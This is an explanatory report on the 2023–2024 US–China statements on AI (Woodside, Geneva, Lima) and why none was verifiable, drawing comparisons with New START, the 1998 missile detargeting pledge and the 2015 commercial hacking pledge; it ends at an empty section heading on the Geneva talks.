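# US–China AI statements of 2023–2024 and why none could be verified

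## What a diplomatic statement commits a state to, and what verification adds

On 15 November 2023, at Woodside in California, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence. Officials met for one round of those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these three steps included definitions, an exchange of data, inspections or any other procedure that would let one government check the other's conduct.

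### From readouts to treaties

Governments record agreements in forms that carry different weight, and the lightest is a pair of readouts. Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, and neither signs the other's, so the two can differ on what happened. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a recent pair. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government wrote that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", a sentence that mentions neither a deadline nor a channel.

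A joint statement is a single text that all the governments concerned accept word for word, though they may have agreed to very little. On 19 November 2026, Xi, President Donald Trump and President Vladimir Putin issued one in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The text contains no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said it would not force countries to comply, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

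The next category is the political commitment, a written text in which states undertake to do something without meaning to bind themselves in law. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies international law, is drafting guidance on how to recognise one. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the first results as chair of its drafting committee. The participants' shared intention decides whether a text is binding, whatever its title. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, but other clauses can contradict it, and the committee wanted lawyers to weigh all the elements together. The International Court of Justice did so in a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, and found that their memorandum of understanding was a binding treaty, although diplomats often use that label for non-binding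 texts.

Treaties are the most binding form of commitment, and the presumption for them is reversed. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, held that commitments in a treaty's text are legal unless the text unquestionably shows a different intention. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the other party may respond with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. By contrast, breaking a political commitment damages a state's credibility and perhaps some goodwill.

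Woodside, Geneva and Lima all belong at the lowest level of commitment. Each government published its own account, and they signed no common text. The two Lima accounts were similar on nuclear weapons, which makes that position harder for either side to disown, but it is still a declaratory statement, a public statement of policy or intent that creates no legal duty and no procedure for checking it. The talks agreed at Woodside and held in Geneva are closer to a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. Lonergan applies the term to the dialogue and incident channel of 2026, and points out that they would not restrain AI development in either country and include no verification or enforcement.

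A more binding form of agreement would not by itself have made the US–China statements verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty but has no inspection system. The Stockholm Document of 1986, in which 35 states agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe, was only a political commitment, yet it gave each state the right to send inspectors onto another's territory.

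### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what the other side is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping a defined commitment. Enforcement means responding when a party is found to have broken one. Photographing a missile base by satellite is monitoring. Concluding from the photograph that the base holds more missiles than a treaty permits is verification, and withholding one's own data in response is enforcement. A state can monitor a rival for decades and still have nothing to verify if the rival never made a definite commitment.

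A commitment that another government can check has five parts:

1. A defined obligation, precise enough that both sides would recognise the same act as a breach.
2. An observable sign of breach, something that looks different when a party cheats.
3. A source of information about that sign, which the party under suspicion cannot simply switch off or fake.
4. A body that judges what the information means.
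5. An agreed response if the judgment is that a party has broken its word.

Arms control agreements have rarely had all five working well. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) between the United States and Russia came close.

### New START as a working example

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. From February 2018, each side could have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. The third limit kept either side from storing enough spare launchers to break out of the treaty quickly.

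The negotiators chose counting rules that fitted what an inspector could see. For missiles, they counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on each one. A re-entry vehicle is the casing that protects a warhead on its way back into the atmosphere, and it holds exactly one. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons, but both countries normally keep those weapons in storage, so an inspector at an airfield would find nothing to count. The negotiators therefore accepted a less accurate limit that they could check, and agreed to count every bomber as one warhead, a rule that the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calls arbitrary.

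Information came from four sources. The first was national technical means, the satellites, sensors and signals interception that a state uses to watch another without the other's help. The treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's. The second was data exchanges, in which each side declared its totals and the number of missile warheads at each base twice a year. Between exchanges, each side notified the other whenever a weapon moved, changed status or flew in a test. The U.S. State Department lists 43 types of these notifications. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could look for it. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier.

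Inspectors checked whether the declarations were true. Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" visits to sites holding only non-deployed ones. On a Type One visit to a missile or submarine base, the host first declared how many re-entry vehicles sat on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The host could cover them to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Arms controllers call this managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits so that inspectors can confirm one fact without seeing other secrets.

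Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but the host did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten and each pick were random, ten picks would find at least one overloaded missile with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Three years of inspections would raise that to 96 percent. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the risk of detection as a deterrent to false declarations.

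Both countries used these rights heavily. In 2011, each carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. A decade after the signing, they had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

The last two parts were weaker. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year, gave the parties a place to raise doubts, but they were its only members and it could settle nothing unless both agreed. In practice each government judged the other's compliance for itself, and the State Department reported its judgment to the Senate each year. The treaty offered little agreed response short of withdrawal, which a party could do on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had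 jeopardised its supreme interests.

### How the checks ended

Both sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, as the Arms Control Association recounts in *New START on the Brink*. Inspections never resumed. From 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors back or to convene the commission. On 28 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it formally suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own data update that March and its notifications from 1 June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures. Russia meanwhile kept promising to respect the treaty's limits.

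The U.S. State Department's findings for 2024 show fairly precisely how the loss of inspections affected verification. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But it thought Russia had probably been close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and "may have exceeded" that number by a small amount at times, so it could not determine whether Russia had complied. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that assessment relied on national technical means. Satellites and other remote collection were enough to rule out a large violation but not to settle whether there had been a small one. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number, though it considered them "uniquely valuable" for the question.

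New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for a year, without verification, but Washington never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. Asked about an informal understanding, US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). Inspectors had once checked the limit missile by missile, but now it was only a declaration by Russia.

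The Shenzhen statement of November 2026 has not changed this. A day later, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, the newspaper Kommersant reported in *Рябков* (2026). China was never a party to New START, and in February 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, ruled out joining nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the United States, Russia and China will inspect one another's bases soon, and describes a substitute in which states would use national and commercial satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This could work without inspectors because it would not count the warheads inside the missiles.

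### The two things the AI statements were about

New START's negotiators had something to count, but it is harder to find something countable in the matters the AI statements covered. Explaining why requires two technical terms.

The Lima statement touches on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, support a decision about it and carry launch orders. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile. Officers judge whether the alarm is real, since sensors have given false ones. Advisers present options to the national leader, and if the leader orders a strike, communications links carry an authenticated order to crews in submarines, missile silos and aircraft. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so all of this may have to happen within minutes. Software could take over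 work at any of these stages, such as sorting sensor data or ranking the options, while a person still gave the order. The Lima statement covers only the decision. Most of the rest is code and procedure, which every nuclear state keeps secret and satellites cannot photograph.

The Woodside statement referred to "advanced AI systems", which neither government defined. The closest equivalent to a warhead count for such a system is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a language model gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, as it processes text in word fragments called tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would then need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴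 FLOP. That would take about 17 days on 10,000 specialised chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

The chips needed for a very large training run fill a large building and draw a great deal of power, so outsiders might detect the run. But training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so a limit fixed in FLOP would permit increasingly capable systems over time. The same chips also run finished models and do scientific computing, and from outside the building those uses can look much like training.

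## Earlier US–China pledges without inspection: missile targeting in 1998 and commercial hacking in 2015

American and Chinese presidents had made promises to each other before without agreeing on inspections or any other way to check them. In 1998 they promised not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries, and in 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Outsiders could follow Chinese hacking month by month, but they had no way to see whether the missile promise was being kept.

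### The 1998 agreement on missile targeting

On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that they would not target the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control" at each other. The agreement takes up one sentence in the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), a reporter asked whether "respective control" referred to weapons on NATO bases in Europe. Berger answered that it meant all missiles under US control and that he would "rather not get into that more specifically". When asked again, he offered to talk about it later.

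The United States had sought the agreement before Jiang's visit in October 1997, but China insisted on pairing it with a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, as Erlanger (1998) reported in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*. The United States refused, partly because its allies in Asia relied on its nuclear protection. By June 1998 China had dropped the condition. At the news conference, Jiang only restated China's own no-first-use pledge, and Clinton said the American position had not changed.

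The model for the 1998 pledge was a January 1994 agreement between Clinton and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia. "Detargeting" means removing the target coordinates from a ballistic missile's guidance computer or replacing them with harmless ones. Three of the four American missile types then held no target, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*. The fourth was the older Minuteman III, whose computer needed a constant reference, so the US military set its target to open ocean.

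Commanders can reverse detargeting by reloading target coordinates "within seconds", according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997). Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, described the Russian case in his testimony to Congress, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997). The Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. A single order from Moscow, sent over a computer network, would restore those targets in ten seconds. Blair added that American missiles could be back on their Russian targets just as fast.

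These figures are for Russian and American missiles, and much less was known about China's. Gill and Mulvenon, in *China and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describe China's missile force as among the "most heavily shrouded and poorly understood" parts of its military.

Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot read the target coordinates in the missile's computer. Inspections would not have helped much either, because even an inspector with access to the guidance computer, which no nuclear state would lightly grant, would have learned only the setting at that moment, and the crew could have changed it before the inspector left. Blair told Congress that nobody knew for sure what Russia had done to honour the 1994 agreement, because the two governments had made no provision for verification. The 1998 pledge had no such provision either, so nobody knew for sure what China had done to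 honour it.

The detargeting pledge was hard to verify partly because of what the two countries chose to promise. Other ways of making missiles less ready to fire would have been easier to check. Blair and colleagues compared several, including removing the warheads. Removing them would take weeks to reverse, surveillance satellites could see it, and inspectors could confirm it under the existing US–Russian arms treaties. China had no such treaty with the United States, but satellites could have watched its silos too.

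### What the targeting agreement was for

Clinton gave three reasons for the agreement in a news conference printed with the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). He said it would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual trust, and send a helpful signal after the recent nuclear tests by India and Pakistan.

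The claim about accidents was much too strong. Changing a missile's target does not stop it from launching. At best it changes where the missile lands, and even that depends on the design. According to Blair, an American missile launched by mistake would fall in the ocean, but a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. The one-sentence agreement with China left open which of these would happen with a Chinese missile.

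The agreement was easier to defend as a political signal. Eleven days before the announcement, White House spokesman Mike McCurry conceded that experts "correctly point out" how quickly a missile's targeting can change, but he defended such an agreement as "partly confidence building" and partly a comment on a country's doctrine for using its weapons (*Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, 1998). China's decision to drop its no-first-use condition fits that reading, since Jiang told reporters the agreement showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries".

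Critics thought the signal was misleading. In *No nukes pointed this way?*, published in the *Washington Times*, Waller (1998) called the agreement "militarily meaningless and completely unverifiable". Waller counted 131 speeches in which Clinton assured Americans they were free from the threat of nuclear missiles. Most referred to Russia, but in at least 32 Clinton said that no country was aiming missiles at Americans. The request to Beijing showed that this had been untrue. An unverifiable promise can still be useful at home, and a president can easily claim more for it than he knows.

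The agreement also seems to have required nothing new of the American military. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), ten days after the announcement, a reporter asked whether US forces would have to do anything to comply. Spokesman Kenneth Bacon replied that US forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994. When asked whether each side might visit the other's arsenal, Bacon said he did not know and that details would be worked out "as necessary".

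At the same summit, however, China agreed to a form of inspection. Washington wanted to send officials to check that supercomputers and other advanced exports were at the sites of their declared civilian buyers. Earlier in June, Erlanger reported that Chinese officials objected to mandatory inspections after shipment, saying these would violate their sovereignty. By the end of the month the two governments had agreed on practices for such visits, and Berger described them as a procedure for verifying, through "visits and inspection", that exports were where they were supposed to be. Inspection was probably easier to agree on here than for missile targeting because China wanted the goods and a visitor can see whether a computer is in the building.

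### The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, at the White House, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks for commercial advantage. The commitment did not cover ordinary spying, so either government could still break into a foreign defence ministry, or even a company, to steal military secrets, provided it was not trying to help its own firms compete.

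Under the 2015 hacking pledge, each government would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious online activity, and a high-level dialogue would meet twice a year to review "the timeliness and quality of responses", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The two governments also planned a hotline. None of these measures gave either side access to the other's hackers or their records.

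The United States relied instead on watching from outside and the threat of punishment. In May 2014 the Justice Department had indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military, for commercial espionage. In April 2015 Obama had authorised sanctions on hackers, and by September the press was reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" Obama said at a joint news conference with Xi, where he promised to watch carefully (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015).

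Xi did not admit to any Chinese commercial hacking. He told reporters that China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets" and would take seriously any information the United States provided. According to Obama, Xi had also said privately that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people. Earlier Chinese statements were similar. When security researchers traced years of corporate theft to a PLA unit in February 2013, foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional".

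### Who could see a breach, and what they counted

Hackers who break into a company's network leave traces on the company's own machines. The company can find malicious software, stolen passwords or files packed up for removal, and can hire a security firm to compare the evidence with other break-ins. Intelligence agencies can add what they learn by intercepting the hackers' communications. None of this required China to admit inspectors, and China could not block access to the evidence.

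The most detailed public count came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye reported 262 network compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) from early 2013 to mid-2016. It suspected the 72 groups responsible of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Of the 262 compromises, 182 were at US organisations and 80 were elsewhere.

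The number of intrusions FireEye documented fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

FireEye itself was more careful. It had seen 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Three of them entered the networks of four semiconductor firms in April and May 2016. At a US technology company, one group gathered data about navigation software into compressed files, probably to send them out. But FireEye lists no case from this period in which anyone observed company files leaving the network, so even these intrusions did not clearly violate the pledge.

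FireEye also could not always tell what a theft was for. Navigation technology is useful to both an airliner manufacturer and a missile designer, and the commitment would not cover theft for missile design. The words "knowingly support" were also hard to apply, because FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and possibly criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree.

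### Whether the pledge caused the fall

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced their pledge. It called the pledge "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave more weight to Xi's military reforms, the public exposure of Chinese operations and American pressure.

FireEye later told McClatchy (2018) that the count had already fallen to "fewer than 30" in the months before the pledge, so more than half of the total fall came before it. Taken at face value, the rounded numbers show the count falling by about 2.5 a month between April 2014 and the summer of 2015, and by a little under 3 a month from then until May 2016. In absolute terms this looks like one continuous trend, but the proportional decline sped up from about 5 percent a month to about 18 percent. The pledge may have contributed to the decline, but these figures are not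 enough to determine how much.

The military reorganisation is a plausible cause, but Xi put the PLA's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, about a year and a half after the decline began. His anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, may have discouraged officers from using military resources to hack for private profit. The indictment of the five PLA officers fits the timing best, since it came in May 2014, just before the decline began. But the timing does not prove that the indictment caused the decline, and all these pressures overlapped.

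The hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly on its customers' networks, and it described the remaining threat as "more focused, calculated". Some of the effort moved elsewhere. A researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that groups whose tools used Chinese characters had carried out a flurry of new espionage against Russian targets from late 2015.

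### Later allegations and denials

By 2018, American investigators were reporting that Chinese hacking had picked up again. In April, FireEye's Mandiant division reported "a surge" of espionage against cloud providers, telecommunications companies and law firms. According to McClatchy, Mandiant suggested that China might prefer these targets because one break-in yields information on many clients and is less likely to be noticed.

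In March 2018, the US Trade Representative, the official responsible for trade policy, formally found that the Chinese government conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain commercial secrets. The Trump administration used the investigation, carried out under Section 301 of the Trade Act, as a legal basis for tariffs. The administration had an interest in a finding against China, but the criminal cases made more specific allegations.

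In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three people connected with Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking firms that included Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. Prosecutors dated the theft from Trimble to early 2016, after the pledge, but did not allege that the Chinese government was behind it. In December 2018 they charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, in a hacking campaign that had continued into that year. American officials said this conduct violated the 2015 commitment. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts. None of the five defendants was in American custody, so no court tested the evidence against them.

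### Unverified and unobservable pledges

Both pledges were unverified, but only compliance with the 1998 one was nearly impossible to observe. If China had kept its missiles aimed at American cities, the evidence would have stayed inside the missiles, and only a spy or an intercepted order could have revealed it. Hacking, by contrast, takes place partly on the victim's computers, where the victim may find evidence of it.

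The United States could gather enough evidence from outside China to accuse and penalize it, but not enough to make China accept the judgment. The evidence was strong that someone had broken in, weaker on who had sent them, and weakest on why. A future pledge would be easier to monitor if it prohibited an act that outsiders can see, whatever the motive. The Lima sentence of November 2024 is closer to the targeting agreement, because a state decides how to use its nuclear weapons entirely inside its own command system, where outsiders cannot see the decision.

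## Woodside, November 2023: an agreement to hold talks

At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed that officials would meet to discuss AI. Neither president promised to limit or disclose anything. This was less than the two governments had promised about missiles in 1998 and hacking in 2015.

### The American and Chinese versions

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which states that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), is two sentences long. The first reports an agreement "to establish China-U.S. government talks on artificial intelligence", and the second gives only the location. The announcement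 does not mention risk, safety or any particular kind of AI.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, compared the two governments' accounts the next day in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). He called the Chinese statement "more vague" because it listed AI with other areas where the governments should cooperate, such as counternarcotics. He added that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

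Sheehan was right about the subject of the talks, which only the American text describes. But the Chinese text states the presidents' commitment more firmly. It says they agreed "to establish" talks, which obliges both governments to hold them, whereas the American phrase "affirmed the need" only expresses an opinion. Because the phrase "advanced AI systems" appears only in the American text, China had not publicly accepted even that loose limit on the subject of the talks.

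The two governments also categorized the talks differently. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023) lists the AI talks under "global governance", next to climate change, and puts military and security matters under a separate heading. In the ministry's *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), Foreign Minister Wang Yi also named AI among "global challenges", along with climate change and the war in Ukraine. White House spokesman John Kirby instead said the two teams would work on AI "particularly in the national security realm", in Grabien's clip *Kirby Says Biden Stands by Calling Xi Jinping a Dictator*. Officials preparing for the talks could have drawn up quite different agendas from these descriptions.

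### The pledge that the press expected

Four days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that the presidents were set to agree to much more than talks. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources who expected a "landmark agreement" to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones, and out of the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

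American officials had said nothing to raise such hopes. On 9 November they told reporters that they were not "talking about a long list of outcomes or deliverables" and that it was "possible" AI would come up, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). On 13 November a reporter asked National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan about the supposed ban. Sullivan said the presidents would discuss AI, but he could not confirm the report and was "not exactly sure where it came from", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Matt Murray, a senior State Department official, said before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

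Other journalists came closer to the outcome. On 14 November, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) predicted such a channel, and one of its sources thought it might be a "working group". In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese politics, Bishop (2023) wrote that he would be "shocked" by a pledge. Semafor also quoted his view that Beijing wanted a working group so that it could "complain about tech controls", meaning American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

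The South China Morning Post had combined two ideas, keeping AI out of nuclear command and limiting its use in drones, of which the first was more realistic. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, told Breaking Defense that it was "the lowest-hanging fruit". The United States had already promised to keep humans in its own nuclear decisions. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that both countries had used autonomous drones for some time and would probably not back off.

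A ban on autonomous weapons needs a definition of them, and China's was unusually narrow. Breaking Defense reported that China counted only systems that, once released, "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated". Almost any drone a military would want to build has an off switch or some human supervision, so China could have signed a ban in those terms and kept nearly all of its programmes.

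### Why no pledge appeared

Officials said little about the missing pledge. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy at the National Security Council, told reporters after the summit that Biden "just very briefly touched on AI as a transformative technology", according to Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023). The New York Times reported that the two sides had not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides told the newspaper that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi instead. This left the nuclear question to private talks, and the aides did not say whether China had refused a pledge or whether Biden had asked for one.

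*Too Much Too Soon*, published by the legal website Lawfare, assumes that the United States wanted an agreement and China was not ready for one. It gives several possible reasons. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI before. The United States was offering only what it had already promised on its own, so China would have won no concession. China might also have valued the proposal less because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The last two are guesses about Chinese motives. The first has some support from Sheehan, who told Semafor that American diplomats had tried to start military AI talks before and felt that the Chinese side "was not seriously engaging".

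Countries other than China also hesitated. In February 2023 the United States had published a non-binding declaration on military AI for other governments to endorse, and the first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. Two days before the Woodside summit, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins said the United States had removed that commitment so that it would not become "a stumbling block for States to endorse". If some of the governments that Washington consulted over nine months would not accept the commitment in a voluntary text, Biden was unlikely to get it from Xi in a four-hour meeting that also covered Taiwan, fentanyl and two wars.

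Some later accounts credit the summit with more than either government announced. Gupta (2024), in *US-China Relations*, writes that the presidents agreed to convene a working group on AI to keep unsupervised AI from controlling critical weapons, especially nuclear ones. Some American officials may well have hoped the talks would lead to that, but the White House sentence and Wang Yi's list mention neither weapons nor a working group in connection with AI.

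### AI beside the other agreements of the day

The presidents did create a working group on illegal drugs, and on that issue each side also took action the other could see. On 16 November the US Commerce Department removed a forensic institute of the Chinese police from its Entity List, a public trade blacklist. It had listed the institute in 2020 over surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. China acted against suppliers of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and began reporting incidents to an international narcotics database that Washington could check, for the first time in nearly three years, according to Gupta.

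Verification came up in public only in connection with the drugs agreement. At Biden's news conference, a reporter said it would take "a lot of trust and verification" and asked whether he trusted Xi. Biden answered "Trust but verify", which he called an old saying, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). On AI, he said only that experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues" and work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable", and nobody asked him how verification might apply to that.

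The two governments named the military channels they would reopen. These included the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual meeting of defence officials, and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings, where naval and air officers discuss how to avoid accidents. Regional commanders would also speak by telephone. China had suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Both militaries already knew who attended these meetings and what they discussed, so a failure to resume them would have been obvious. On 21 December the two countries' most senior officers held a video call.

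Isaac Kardon, another of the Carnegie analysts, pointed out that none of the military channels was new and thought none would do much to reduce tension. But the governments had at least agreed on which channels to restart.

The agreement on air travel was more specific than the one on AI. The governments promised a "significant further increase" in scheduled passenger flights early in 2024. Although "significant" is vague, the promise had a rough date, and anyone can count the flights in an airline timetable. The presidents announced no format, date or agenda for the AI talks. Each government also listed subjects for regular consultations between officials, from export controls to disability issues, and neither list included AI.

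### What there was to verify

Neither government could have verified the Woodside agreement, even with complete knowledge of the other's AI work, because the agreement contained no commitments about AI models. Suppose that in January 2024 American intelligence had obtained the records of every Chinese data centre and found a company training a dangerous model without testing it. The United States could have protested, but it could not have accused China of breaking the agreement. China would have been in the same position if it had learned this about an American company.

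The two governments had agreed only to meet. Outsiders could easily check whether they did, but a meeting would not reveal how either country was building or using AI. The presidents had not said how senior the officials should be or how often they should talk, so a single session at any level would fulfill the agreement. In 2015, by contrast, Obama and Xi had agreed that their dialogue on hacking would meet twice a year.

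American and Chinese arms control officials had already discussed a more specific proposal, to notify each other of missile launches, when they met in Washington on 7 November, according to Gupta. A promise like that is narrow, but a government would know the other side had broken it if its own satellites detected a launch without a notice. Neither the White House readout nor Wang Yi's list of outcomes mentions the proposal.

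Sheehan thought a modest start on AI made sense. He advised Washington to learn how China regulated AI and to exchange good practice before aiming for binding agreements, because he expected each country's domestic rules to affect how companies built models more than any international text would. Biden had issued domestic rules of this kind two weeks before the summit, in an executive order of 30 October that required developers of models that posed security risks to notify the US government when training them and to share their safety test results. Sheehan's advice was reasonable, because governments still working out their own rules can hardly write joint ones. But learning how another country regulates a new technology takes repeated meetings, and the presidents had not promised more than one.

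### From Woodside to Geneva

Officials then had to decide who would attend and what they would discuss. Sheehan noted that it was still an open question who would represent China. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote most of the country's AI regulations and had drafted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit in Britain at the start of November. The two bodies had different skills and different concerns about AI, so the choice would affect what the Americans could usefully ask.

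The governments also disagreed about China's access to the technology. On 17 October the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and put the Chinese chip designer Biren on the Entity List. At Woodside, Xi told Biden that "stifling China's technological progress" was a way to hold back the country's development, and that China would not accept it. Biden said the United States would continue to prevent others from using advanced US technology against US security. The Washington Times (2023) reported the day after the summit that Biden also faced critics at home, who warned that the Chinese government could not be trusted on AI.

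In Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024, Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed preparations for the AI talks, at the first high-level meeting between the two governments since Woodside. Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reports that Sullivan told a conference three days later that they had made progress toward starting an AI dialogue in "the spring". This was the first rough date for the talks. The two men's nine hours of meetings also covered Taiwan, Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Korean peninsula.

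They also agreed to arrange a telephone call between the presidents "sooner rather than later". The television channel NY1 (2024) reported that Biden and Xi spoke on 2 April and discussed AI, drugs, military communications and climate change. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May, almost six months after the summit.

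## Geneva, May 2024: one round of talks and no joint text

On 14 May 2024, Chinese and American officials discussed AI for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, the first time the two governments had met on the subject. Roughly nine officials attended from each side, according to a Bloomberg account carried by The Japan Times. The meeting fulfilled the only promise about AI that Biden and Xi had made at Woodside. The officials produced no joint text, and each government published its own summary the next day.

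### What each side planned to discuss

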